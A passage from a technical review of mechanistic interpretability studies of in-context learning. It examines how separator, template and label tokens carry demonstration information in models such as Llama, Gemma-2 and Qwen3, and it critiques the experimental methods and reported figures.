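| Each separator to its label | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.39 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Labels to final separator | −5.14 | −10.03 | −11.36 | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Without demonstrations, the model scored 50.65%, which is 17.9 points below the baseline. Random guessing would give 32.5%.

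The three cuts to the demonstrations lowered performance by 30.6, 3.4 and 10.2 points, which suggests that the useful information in a demonstration doesn't all go from text to separator to label to query. If it did, breaking the chain anywhere would lose all of it, and each cut should lower performance by about 17.9 points.

The largest of these effects came from cutting the demonstrations' texts off from their separators, which left the model at about 38%, well below its score with no demonstrations at all. Losing the demonstrations' content cannot alone explain that drop, because a model with no demonstrations lacks the content too, so the damaged demonstrations must have made things worse. One plausible explanation is that a colon that can't attend to its own text still produces a state that later tokens use. That state is unlike those produced in training, and it could distort the representations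 of the labels, the later demonstrations and the query.

The smallest loss, 3.4 points, fits this explanation. It occurred when the label couldn't attend to the separator. The label then didn't receive the separator's state, good or bad, but could still attend to the text, so the loss should be small if reading the text directly is enough. Gao and Gao found heads that move information directly from the sentence to the label, though in other models.

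The layers where these cuts matter are further evidence against a single chain from text to separator to label to query. The losses from cutting the separator-to-label and label-to-query links stop growing about halfway up the network, so whatever travels along those links has mostly arrived by then. But extending the text-to-separator cut into the upper half adds almost 15 points to the loss. Information that reached the separators that late could hardly have gone through the labels to the query. Cho and colleagues also call the effect in later layers unexpectedly high.

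Cutting a similar number of links at random does little harm, but this is a weak control for the text-to-separator cut. The random cuts are scattered across the prompt, so no token loses access to all of its example's text. Cutting the links from the text to some other template token would be a fairer comparison.

### Routes around the chain

Cho and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms run alongside their circuit, and they suggest three.

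Several copies of the circuit may run in parallel, with different heads in the same layer doing different steps. This would explain why the effects spread over many layers, but not why cutting every separator-to-label link in every layer does so little damage, since that cut breaks all the copies at once.

The model may also predict a label without the demonstrations, by applying general knowledge to the query's text. The final separator encodes this text, and the residual stream carries the encoding directly to the output. The model would then keep some accuracy without the demonstrations. But when the final separator was cut off from the labels, Llama 3 8B scored 58.3%, about 8 points above its score without demonstrations, so some information from the demonstrations was still reaching the output.

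The information may have passed directly from one separator to another. By the second arrow in the film prompt, the model has already tried to predict the second text's label. It could use that prediction at a later arrow without going through a label token. When Cho and colleagues cut all the links between separators, accuracy fell by 1.56 points, so the model either relied little on this route or could largely compensate for losing it.

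These routes can stand in for one another, so the losses from single cuts are not shares of a total.

### What the query can do without

Bai and colleagues studied the question from the query's side. Each demonstration in their news prompts had "Article: …" on one line and "Answer: Business" on the next, with a blank line between demonstrations. They sorted the tokens into three groups. Template tokens are the cue words, colons and newlines. Stopwords are the text's punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", with the list of function words taken from the task instruction. Content tokens are the remaining words of the text.

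They never hid the labels, and they masked the other groups only from the query, so a colon in a demonstration could still attend to that demonstration's article. They call a group performance-critical if accuracy is much higher when the query can attend to that group than when it can attend to no demonstrations, and if removing the group from the full prompt makes accuracy much lower.

These are average accuracies over six datasets, in per cent, for four more models:

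| Model | No demonstrations | Labels and content words | Labels and stopwords | Labels and template | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 25.6 | 41.2 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 13B | 19.0 | 38.0 | 55.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

With the labels and template visible, the models did nearly as well as with the whole prompt visible. Content words helped much less, and in two of the models accuracy was lower than with no demonstrations. The number of tokens doesn't explain this, since the prompts had about four times as many content tokens as template tokens. Bai and colleagues also tested letting the query attend only to the labels and ten randomly chosen tokens, either all from the template or all from the content words. Mistral 7B reached 76.3% with template tokens and 58.0% with content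 words. They found the same ordering in translation and question answering.

The template does not replace the labels either. When the query in Llama 33B could attend to the template but not the labels, average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.8%. Accuracy at classifying question types (TREC) didn't change, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.2% to 17.3%.

The results of the opposite test, hiding only the template, need more careful reading. In the tables published by Bai and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scores 0.9%, 61.0%, 50.6% and 12.9% on four datasets in this test, exactly what it scores when the query can see only the labels and content words. The scores should differ, because hiding only the template should leave the stopwords visible too. The match is partly explained by newlines, which belong to both the template and the stopword groups and were hidden in the main experiments whenever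 either group was. Even so, it is hard to believe that seeing all the other stopwords would leave all four averages unchanged.

An appendix to the longer version of the paper repeats the test with newlines visible. (The caption of its results table describes them as hidden, but the text describes them as visible, and the scores are very different from those in the main tables.) Hiding the rest of the template lowered the score by 7.7 points in Llama 2 7B instead of 32.8, and by 9.2 in Llama 33B instead of 32.7. Across all the models, the reported losses ranged from 2.4 to 17.9 points, compared with 22.8 to 37.6 before. The cue words and colons matter, but much of the original effect came from the newlines.

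In this template, a newline separates the article from "Answer:", so its representation can hold information about the article. The blank line comes after the label, so its tokens can combine information from the article and the label, which no separator before the label can do. The blank line also marks where one example ends and the next begins.

### Deleting words and disguising the template

Bai and colleagues tested whether the visible tokens carried information from the content words by deleting those words from the prompt. The query could attend to the same labels, template and stopwords as when the content words were only hidden, but these tokens could no longer contain information from the content words. Accuracy was lower in every model. Llama 33B fell from 80.1% with the content hidden to 70.4% with it deleted, and Llama 7B from 72.8% to 54.9%.

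The labels, template tokens or stopwords must therefore carry some useful information from the content, but this comparison, like the compression experiment of Wang and colleagues, can't show which of them do. Some of the loss may also occur because a prompt whose examples consist of stray commas and articles is strange. Deleting the stopwords instead made almost no difference.

Deleting the template from the whole prompt reduced accuracy to 0% on every task because nothing was left to prompt for an answer. Deleting it only from the demonstrations, and keeping it in the query, reduced Llama 33B's average accuracy from 81.6% to 63.0%, and the smaller models' accuracy fell much more.

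Next they kept the tokens in place but changed what they were. They swapped the cues for input and output, so that "Answer:" came before the article and "Article:" before the label. They also tried random strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:", either the same strings in every example or new ones each time. These changes applied to the query as well. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Template | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
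|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Cues swapped | 57.8 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Same random strings throughout | 52.6 | 15.5 | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| New random strings each time | 38.8 | 11.6 | 24.3 | 64.2 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the cue words and their repetition both help. To test structure separately from repetition, they used a single demonstration. Random cue strings reduced Llama 7B's score from 64.3% to 10.2%, and removing the template reduced it to 0%.

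A random string comes after the article just as "Answer:" does, so the model could gather the article's content there too. If the separator were only a convenient place to store a summary, its wording shouldn't matter much. The results suggest that the models also rely on it as a cue. But the experiment can't rule out that a familiar word like "Answer" triggers the gathering, or that a strange string at the end of the query disrupts the answer even when every demonstration has a good summary.

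Cho and colleagues varied their SST-2 template, which gave 91.6% accuracy in its original form. Replacing each colon with "@" left accuracy at 91.4%, while "hello" reduced it to 78.9% and "positive" to 71.5%. Removing the colons gave 85.7%. Removing the colons, newlines and cue words gave 51.0%, about the same as guessing, although the reviews and their labels still alternated. They argue that the model uses these tokens to split the prompt into parts, and that almost any token will do if it recurs in the right places. One would expect a neutral mark like "@" to work about as well as the colon, as it did, if the token's main job is to show where the label goes.

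### Replacing the content and keeping the template

Masking cannot distinguish content from template, because it removes both. A toy version of the film prompt shows how replacement can distinguish them. Suppose the margin at the final arrow is $2MC$ nats. $M$ is 1 if later tokens get the signal that labels follow arrows, and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 if the class of each text reaches the final arrow by some route, and 0 otherwise. In the intact prompt both are 1, so the margin is 2 nats, and the model gives the right label a probability of 88% if only foo and bar are possible.

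One experiment masks the links out of the earlier arrows. Another replaces what those links carry with states from a prompt that has the same arrows but random words in place of the texts and labels.

| What the earlier arrows supply | Can a probe find the class there? | Margin with links masked | Margin with content replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later tokens need | No | 2 | 2 |
| The template cue only | No | 0 | 2 |
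| The cue, and content that also arrives by another route | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| The cue, and content that arrives no other way | Yes | 0 | 0 |

When the arrow only marks the template, masking it reduces the margin $M$ to 0, which makes the arrow look essential. Replacing it with the arrow from the random-word prompt doesn't change $M$, because that arrow also comes before a label. Replacement lowers $M$ only in the bottom row. A probe gives a different result from both masking and replacement, as it finds the class in both of the last two rows.

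Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) ran the replacement test on Google's Gemma-2 models in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*. They used five tasks with short inputs: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. A tab separated each input from its output, and a newline separated the examples.

For each prompt, the researchers made a corrupted copy in which random words replaced all the inputs and outputs, including the query. The tabs and newlines stayed, and each replacement had as many tokens as the original, so positions didn't change. To remove the content from a link between two positions, they replaced the earlier position's keys and values with those from the corrupted copy, in every layer and head, but only when the later position attended to it. Other positions still attended to the originals.

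They then applied this to every link into or out of a separator, except the final one, where the model gives its answer. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after, on 100 test cases per task.

| Task | 2B, 1 demonstration | 2B, 10 demonstrations | 9B, 10 demonstrations | 27B, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99 → 87 | 100 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Capitalising | 39 → 29 | 99 → 91 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 95 |
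| Past tense | 62 → 41 | 99 → 92 | 100 → 98 | 100 → 99 |
| Country to capital | 80 → 62 | 88 → 85 | 90 → 90 | 89 → 90 |
| Athlete to sport | 89 → 86 | 91 → 93 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 |

With ten demonstrations, the average loss was about 5 points in the smallest model and about 1 point in the two larger ones. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that separators may signal that the prompt follows a template, but that information about the task doesn't have to pass through them. In these models, it could pass directly from the inputs to the labels.

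The losses were larger with a single demonstration, averaging about 13 points in the 2B model. This could mean that separators carry some useful content when the prompt offers little other information, or that the states from the random-word prompt interfered, which would matter more with only one example to outweigh them. The near absence of a drop in the larger models is easier to interpret, because interference could only have made the result worse. Separators also mattered more when some of the examples were ambiguous.

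### Whether the two results conflict

Bakalova and colleagues argue that cutting links in Llama 3 doesn't establish that separators carry content. Zeroing a link removes any information it carries about the template as well as the text, and Cho and colleagues did not check which loss mattered. Their result could fit any of the last three rows of the toy table.

The templates that Cho and colleagues list have cues like "sentiment:" and "topic:", with the colon as the separator, while Bakalova and colleagues use a tab. Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that the templates differ, though they describe the earlier one as using the word "label". A word like "sentiment" names the property the model has to work out. The tab has no such hint before it, so it might prompt less of a summary. Llama models did much worse when Bai and colleagues replaced the cue words with random strings, so this difference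 could matter.

The difference in tasks seems more important. An input like "France" is one word, which the label token can read directly. The sentiment of a long review is spread over many words that may conflict, and some token has to combine them. The label token could do this itself, but reading a separator that has already combined them might take less computation. The example's content might therefore be useful at a colon after a review, even if it is unnecessary at a tab after "France".

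However, one of the cuts in Llama 3 8B is evidence against this. In sentence classification with the colon template, the cut removed everything that passed directly from each separator to its label, whether content or cue, and performance fell by 3.4 points. So even with long texts, that model could do almost as well when the labels received nothing directly from the separators. This agrees with the Gemma-2 results and suggests that the merging step is not the main route, although the separators may supply a second copy of information the labels get elsewhere.

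Accuracy fell by 30.6 points when separators couldn't attend to their texts. This is the main causal evidence that separators need the content, but it is hard to interpret because accuracy fell below its level without demonstrations. A cleaner test would replace the text with another of the opposite class, only on the links into the separators, so that they had normal states with the wrong content. If accuracy did not fall, the original loss would have come from abnormal states. If the answers shifted towards the wrong label, later tokens would have to be using the content. Cho and colleagues did not run such a test, and Bakalova and colleagues did not test sentence classification.

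## What a label token stores about its demonstration

To help label the query, the state at foo in the film prompt has to supply both the label's identity and the fact that the text before it was favourable. Gao and Gao propose that the model keeps these facts apart by storing the label's identity in foo's value vector and the class of the preceding text in its key vector. A head at the final arrow whose query vector encodes "favourable" will match foo's key, attend to foo, and copy foo's value. They call each label token a slot because it works like a memory entry that is looked up by its key and returns its value.

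They tested this in three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, mainly by patching between prompts that differ in only one respect.

### The label in the value, the class in the key

In the earlier arithmetic, the attention head gave foo a score of 3 and gave bar and the first token of the prompt scores of 1 each, so it wrote mostly foo's value at the final arrow.

If the keys hold only the class of the text, exchanging foo and bar throughout the prompt changes only the values, and the attention weights stay the same. The head still attends mostly to the label after the warm and funny film, but that label is now bar, so the head copies bar.

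If the labels stay the same and the first text is instead changed to "A cold and tedious film", foo's key means "unfavourable", and its score drops to 1. The three weights become a third each, so foo no longer gets the largest one. The head's values are the same as before, so the change comes entirely from the keys.

Gao and Gao ran both experiments on prompts with more demonstrations, and added a control that replaces a sentence with another of the same class and length. These are the results in Qwen3-4B, where the last two columns show how much of the effect they could reproduce by patching only the keys or only the values of the eight heads that read the labels most sharply:

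| Change to the prompt | Change in margin (nats) | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Replace a sentence with one of the same class | +0.08 | at most ±0.06 | at most ±0.06 |

The evidence that the value holds the label is strong. Exchanging the labels also lowered the margin by 5.55 nats in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. In Qwen, patching the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. In these models, several heads share each set of keys and values, and 3 of the 72 sets in those layers accounted for about half of the effect. The keys had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, which Gao and Gao don't explain.

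The evidence that the key holds the class is weaker. The paper's main text attributes 2.35 of the 2.87 nats to the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29, but its table of effects lists the same figure for keys and values patched at the same time. The clean separation of keys from values therefore comes from the eight heads, whose keys account for about a fifth of the effect.

The published figures for Llama also combine keys and values, so they show at which layers the class matters but not whether the key or the value holds it. Patching either layers 7 to 13 or layers 14 to 20 lowered the margin by 0.15 nats, compared with a total effect of 0.23 nats. Patching the first seven or last seven layers did almost nothing. The total effects in Llama and SmolLM3 (0.33 nats) were much smaller than in Qwen, although the sets of prompts differed.

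Gao and Gao conclude from the same-class control that only the class of a sentence affects the answer, which is true on average. But the margin on a single prompt typically moved by about 1 nat, up or down, judging by the width of the 95% confidence interval for that average (−0.07 to +0.23 over 168 prompts). The wording of a demonstration can evidently matter in a particular prompt, perhaps because one film review resembles the query more than another does, but these effects cancel out over the whole set. We can't tell from the averages whether the label token carries any information about the wording.

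### Heads that write the class

The embedding of the label foo contains no information about films, so attention has to add the class. Gao and Gao attribute this step to about twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23. Each head attends from the label to the words of the sentence it labels and adds the class to the label's residual stream.

All of these heads write along a single direction $u$. For a task with two classes, one direction is enough, since the state can move one way along it for favourable texts and the other way for unfavourable ones:

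$$h^{y_i} \;\rightarrow\; h^{y_i} + c_i\,u, \qquad c_i > 0 \text{ if } x_i \text{ is favourable}, \quad c_i < 0 \text{ if not}$$

The direction $u$ is the same whether the label is foo or bar. On held-out prompts, the sign of $c_i$ matched the class 95% to 100% of the time. Each task has its own $u$, so the direction for sentiment differs from the one that separates animals from food.

The top twenty writers together account for 64% to 92% of the effect of changing a sentence, but no single one accounts for more than 5%. Removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the model doesn't depend on any small group of them. The word "writer" should be used with caution because it describes what these heads do when they are patched as a group, and many other heads in the same layers may do a little of the same work.

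Adding the class direction to the label tokens also works better when the addition is spread over several layers. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao found that adding it all at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same amount among layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the amount, the single-layer gain fell to 0.20 and the four-layer gain rose to 0.69. They suggest that each layer uses and modifies what earlier layers wrote, and that a single large addition would bypass this process.

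### Writing the class by hand

These models never learn some rules in context, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Examples are rules based on digits, a word's third letter, or whether a word has an even number of letters. Gao and Gao found that the models don't represent any of these properties linearly at the arrow, in any layer. But the researchers could read a text's language by layer 8 and its topic or sentiment by layer 13, and the models could learn to label all three.

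This suggests that a label token can only store a class that the model has already worked out. To test this, Gao and Gao took prompts with a parity rule and wrote the class direction into the model's states by hand at layer 16. Accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 71%. Writing a random direction made little difference, and writing into the labels of the wrong class made the answers worse.

The result shows that the later stages work if they are given a usable class. The intervention wrote the direction both at the labels whose class matched the query's and at the query itself, and writing it in only one of these places had almost no effect. The experimenters therefore had to know the parity of the query word as well as those of the demonstrations, so the model only had to do the matching and copying. Without the intervention, the label tokens lacked a usable class, and the model was equally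 unable to classify the query.

Gao and Gao describe the link between linear representation and learning as correlational. If the link holds up, it would be useful to train a probe for the class at the arrow before writing a few-shot prompt, to see whether the model represents the class at all.

### What happens to finer detail

A model trained on ordinary text already represents the distinction between favourable and unfavourable reviews before it sees the prompt. A category with an arbitrary boundary is harder, because the model has to find the boundary from the examples. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a task with such a category in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* to follow what happens to the details of a demonstration as the network processes its label token.

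The experiment used the string-length task described earlier, in which LLaMA-7B must answer 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for the rest. The strings had one to ten random characters, and each prompt contained eight demonstrations. For each layer, the researchers collected the states at the label tokens from 1,000 samples and kept the two directions along which those states varied most. They then grouped the states by string length and measured how far apart the groups were.

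The groups were furthest apart at layer 2 and then gradually merged. By layer 12, states with the same label were mixed together regardless of string length. The states for 0 and 1 stayed apart in every layer, which is unsurprising because the tokens at those positions are themselves 0 and 1.

To test whether the model uses the string's length, Zheng and colleagues found the ten directions in the label states that best predicted it and deleted them in one layer at a time. Deleting them in an early layer badly damaged accuracy, but deleting them at about layer 13 or later made little difference. They conclude that the label token first holds a detailed record of its string and later holds a more abstract summary of the string and its answer, which no longer depends on the exact length.

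That would fit the same-class control in Qwen, where the average answer depended on a sentence's class and hardly at all on which sentence it was. But the length result has other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the relevant information had already reached later tokens by layer 13. Saliency measurements in the same model are some evidence against this, since the links from the labels to the final position were still the most important ones at layer 14. Another possible explanation is that the late layers store the length in a form that the ten directions miss. Training a new probe on the altered states would test this.

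The choice of ten directions is also a problem. Zheng and colleagues write that they picked this number to balance isolating the length in early layers against preserving the abstract information in later ones, so the small effect in late layers is partly a result of that choice. Every string of six or more characters has the label 1, so directions that predict the length will also tend to distinguish 0 from 1. Some of the damage in early layers may therefore have come from making the labels harder to tell apart.

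It is also unclear what the abstract summary would contain. If each label token stored only a rough length, "short" or "long", the model could label most strings correctly but would have trouble near the boundary, where it has to distinguish five-character strings, labelled 0, from six-character strings, labelled 1. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on this task was 80%, which is what it would get if it were always right on six of the ten lengths and guessed on the four nearest the boundary. A breakdown of its errors by length would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't include one.

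Another of their experiments shows that how much each label token adds can depend on the task. They overwrote the states at the labels with zeros or random values, starting with one label and then adding more. When the task was to name capital cities, accuracy did not fall until they had overwritten every label. In the string task, it fell steadily with each label they overwrote. One intact pair, such as Japan and Tokyo, is enough to show that the task is to name the capital, but each of the eight strings has a different length and narrows down the boundary a little further.

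### Specific words, types or the relation between them

In a task like naming capitals, the state at the label "Tokyo" might give the final position information about the words "Japan" and "Tokyo" themselves. It might convey only that inputs are countries and outputs are cities, or it might convey that each output is the capital of its input. "Class" is not a useful description of what these labels store, because every demonstration follows the same rule.

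Bakalova and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in Gemma-2 2B. They first kept only a small set of links between positions and replaced the content carried by all the others, so that information could not easily reach the answer by another route. They then took the keys and values that the final position read from the labels and swapped in those from other prompts they had written to preserve some kinds of information and remove others.

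| What the substituted demonstrations preserve | Example | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The relation, with different words | Other countries with their capitals | No loss |
| The types of input and output, without the relation | France with London, Canada with Beijing | Failure on four of the five tasks |
| Neither | Unrelated words | Failure on all five tasks |

In the first row, labels from a prompt about other countries worked just as well, so the specific words don't matter. A probe might still find the word Japan in the state at Tokyo, but the answer at the final position doesn't depend on it.

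The middle row shows that the labels usually convey the relation. When countries were paired with the wrong capitals, the model often still answered with a word of the right type, so it kept the information that the mismatched pairs preserved.

The exception was the task of naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy even when the demonstrations paired athletes with the wrong sports. It seems to have needed only the information that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports, and to have inferred the relation between them from what it had already learned.

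Bakalova and colleagues connect this to the finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels barely hurt performance. If the model can identify the task from the types alone, it doesn't matter whether each pair is correct. But this explanation can't apply to the film prompt, because foo and bar are the same type of word, and the model can tell which one is right only from their pairing with the reviews.

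It doesn't apply to every task with familiar labels either. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested models of about one billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, including sentiment and hate speech, and found that accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels in the prompt. When a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations lowered accuracy.

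### Why the keys matter in one study and not in another

Bakalova and colleagues also replaced only the keys at the labels with keys from other valid prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. With ten demonstrations, it went from 80% to 81% on capitals and stayed at 94% on past tenses. They conclude that labels pass on information about the task through their values alone. This seems to contradict Gao and Gao, who found the class of each sentence in the keys.

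The two tasks have different requirements, which explains most of the conflict. In the film prompt, the final arrow needs information that determines which of the two labels it attends to. In the capitals prompt, any of the labels can supply the relation, so attending to Tokyo instead of Ottawa makes no difference to the answer.

The test with capitals also swapped keys between prompts that followed the same rule. If every key in both prompts held the same signal, such as "this is a clear example of the task", the swap would leave that signal in place. So the result shows that the keys don't need to hold anything about the individual example, but they could still hold something that valid examples have in common.

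In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones, which fit more than one rule. For instance, "put" followed by "put" fits both copying a word and giving its past tense. They also stopped the examples from attending to one another, so that each key could reflect only its own example. In Gemma-2 2B, the heads that assemble information about the task at the end of the prompt attended more to the clear examples. This preference disappeared when the researchers gave the ambiguous examples keys taken from clear ones, so the keys must contain some information about how well an example identifies the task. The researchers replaced each example's keys as a group, so the result doesn't show that this information is in the label token's key.

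### Labels as a list of possible answers

In the account so far, the label token's value encodes the label, such as "foo", and a later head copies it. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly this can constrain the model's answer. Liu gave models short animal descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each followed by the label "dog" or "cat".

When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters almost always preferred "cat" for a description of a dog. Their accuracy on dogs was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

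Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five words unrelated to the descriptions: foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. The four models tested assigned these words a combined 42% to 67% of the next-token probability, and assigned "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers, and that retrieving from this list overrides their understanding of the text.

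"Override" may be the wrong description of these measurements. A person who saw eight descriptions labelled with nonsense words would probably also expect another nonsense word next. Liu considers the result inconsistent with the theory that models infer a hidden task from the prompt, because random nonsense labels don't correspond to any coherent task. But "answer with one of these words" is also a task, and the one the examples support best.

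One of Liu's own tests shows that models are not always limited to the labels in the demonstrations. In a version with four animals, the demonstrations used only cat, bird and fish, and the query described a dog. If the models could answer only with labels they had seen, they should have given dog almost no probability.

| Model | Probability of dog, all four labels shown | Probability of dog, dog never shown |
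|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Leaving dog out lowered its probability in every model, but the probability remained substantial in two of them. Copying the values of the three labels could not produce this result, but it would be expected if labels also convey their type, as in the test with countries and capitals. Cat, bird and fish indicate that the answer is an animal, and the model can then supply the right one. Foo and vex don't belong to a type that includes dog.

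Liu also reports that the models identify the correct animal in their middle layers and discard it later. In Llama-3.2-1B, converting the states at layers 9 to 11 directly into predictions gave almost 100% accuracy, even when every demonstration was labelled cat, and accuracy fell to zero by layer 14. However, Liu's main accuracy measure uses only descriptions of dogs. If this test does too, a middle layer that favoured dog over cat for every input would also score 100%. In that case, the test would need to include descriptions of cats to show that the model had identified the animal.

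### Labels that already mean something

When the labels are real words, their ordinary meaning can favour the same answer as the demonstrations or a different one. Gao and Gao measured the two influences by writing each prompt twice, once with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food, and once with the labels swapped.

In both versions, the correct answer is the one that the demonstrations support. Let $R$ be how much the demonstrations contribute to the margin, and $P$ how much the meaning of the label words contributes. With natural labels, the two add up, and with exchanged labels, they oppose each other:

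$$m_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{natural}} + m_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_{\text{natural}} - m_{\text{exchanged}}}{2}$$

The experiment used four sizes of the Qwen3 base model, with twelve demonstrations per prompt and four kinds of distinction: topic, language, sentiment, and question versus statement. All margins are in nats.

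| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | $R$ (demonstrations) | $P$ (word meaning) | $P/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

In the smallest model, the demonstrations and the ordinary meaning of the words have equal influence. Both influences grow with model size, but that of the demonstrations grows more, and the 8-billion-parameter model favours the exchanged labels by about three to one. An instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model had much larger values of both ($R = 7.30$ and $P = 6.75$), but almost the same ratio as the base model.

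The formulas split any pair of margins into two numbers, whether or not the model computes them separately. For instance, if demonstrations work better when their labels make sense, that benefit would count towards $P$. However, there is some evidence for separate mechanisms. Gao and Gao report that the effect of word meaning lies mostly outside the heads that write and read the label slots. When they removed most of the MLPs' contributions at the query, the margin fell by 3.8 nats with natural labels, but by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. So the label token probably doesn't have to store the association between the word "animal" and a sentence about a dog, because the model can supply it from general knowledge when it processes the query.

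They also found that removing certain heads increased $P$, so these heads reduce the influence of word meaning. The summed effect of these heads rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the margin on exchanged labels rose with it. This suggests that such heads help larger models follow unusual labels, but the evidence is limited to four models and a sum of effects measured one head at a time.

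The gradual change in the table bears on an older claim that only large models can follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) defends a strong version of this claim. It tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts with up to eight systematically mislabelled demonstrations, such as NEG for every positive review, and concluded that few-shot prompts cannot override what label words mean to models of this size.

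The main evidence for this conclusion is a "semantic override rate" of zero across all models and tasks. But the study defines this rate as the share of predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. These two labels are always different, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

With flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label on 53% of the film reviews in SST-2 and 52% of those in IMDB. Without demonstrations, it labelled about 90% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, so eight flipped examples raised its agreement with the flipped labels from about 10% to about half. Like the smaller Qwen3 models, it then followed the demonstrations about as often as the words of the review. This happened even though the prompt began with an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG, which somewhat favoured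 the correct labels.

Agreement was lower on tasks with more labels. On news topics it was 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. The models' ability to follow flipped labels depends on the task, and eight demonstrations are often too few for them to do so.

More demonstrations help even very small models. Wang, Tse and Zhu consistently flipped the labels in their 16 classification datasets and scored the models on the flipped answers, with up to 32 demonstrations. Every model improved on its score without demonstrations, and the transformers improved most as the number of demonstrations grew. But the starting scores were low, because a model that understands the label words will usually give the ordinary answer when it has no demonstrations, and that answer counts as wrong here. A gain can therefore mean that the model went from well below chance to about chance. The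 smallest Qwen3 model was roughly at chance with twelve demonstrations.

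## How earlier demonstrations change the summaries of later ones

A label token's state could depend on earlier demonstrations as well as its own. In the film prompt, for example, bar can attend to everything before it, including the first film and its label, foo. Researchers call this effect of earlier demonstrations on later ones contextualisation.

Without it, the state $r_i$ at label $i$ would depend only on its own demonstration (and its position). With it, the state also depends on the demonstrations before it:

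$$r_i = f(x_i, y_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i = f(x_i, y_i \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1})$$

In the first case, the final position has to do all the comparing of demonstrations itself, whereas in the second, earlier positions have done some of it before the final position reads the labels.

### A circuit that keeps the demonstrations apart

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the first formula is enough for Gemma-2. They kept only the links from each input to its own label, from the labels to the final separator, and from the query to the final separator. They call this the parallel circuit because it processes each demonstration separately. For all other links between positions, they substituted keys and values from the random-word prompts described earlier, which preserve the template but none of the content.

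This test shows whether a few links are sufficient for the task, while masking a link shows whether that link is necessary.

The table gives percentage accuracy with ten demonstrations. In each cell, the first number is for the full model, the second for the parallel circuit, and the third for the parallel circuit with some links between demonstrations restored.

| Task | Links restored | 2B | 9B | 27B |
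|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | None | 100 / 96 / 96 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| Past tense | Neighbouring inputs, neighbouring labels | 99 / 93 / 94 | 100 / 84 / 98 | 100 / 88 / 98 |
| Athlete to sport | Neighbouring inputs, neighbouring labels | 91 / 80 / 87 | 96 / 85 / 93 | 97 / 86 / 94 |
| Country to capital | Neighbouring inputs, neighbouring labels | 88 / 41 / 80 | 90 / 78 / 89 | 89 / 80 / 89 |
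| Capitalising | Each label to all later labels | 99 / 55 / 97 | 100 / 16 / 97 | 100 / 34 / 90 |

In the 2B model, the parallel circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but only 56% on capitalising words and 47% on naming capital cities. With the parallel circuit, the larger models did much better at naming capital cities but even worse at capitalising words, so the need for contextualisation doesn't shrink on every task as models grow.

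The effect also depends on the number of demonstrations. On the capitalising task, the full 2B model's score rose from 39% with one demonstration to 99% with ten. The parallel circuit, which had to process each demonstration separately, barely improved, from 54% to 55%.

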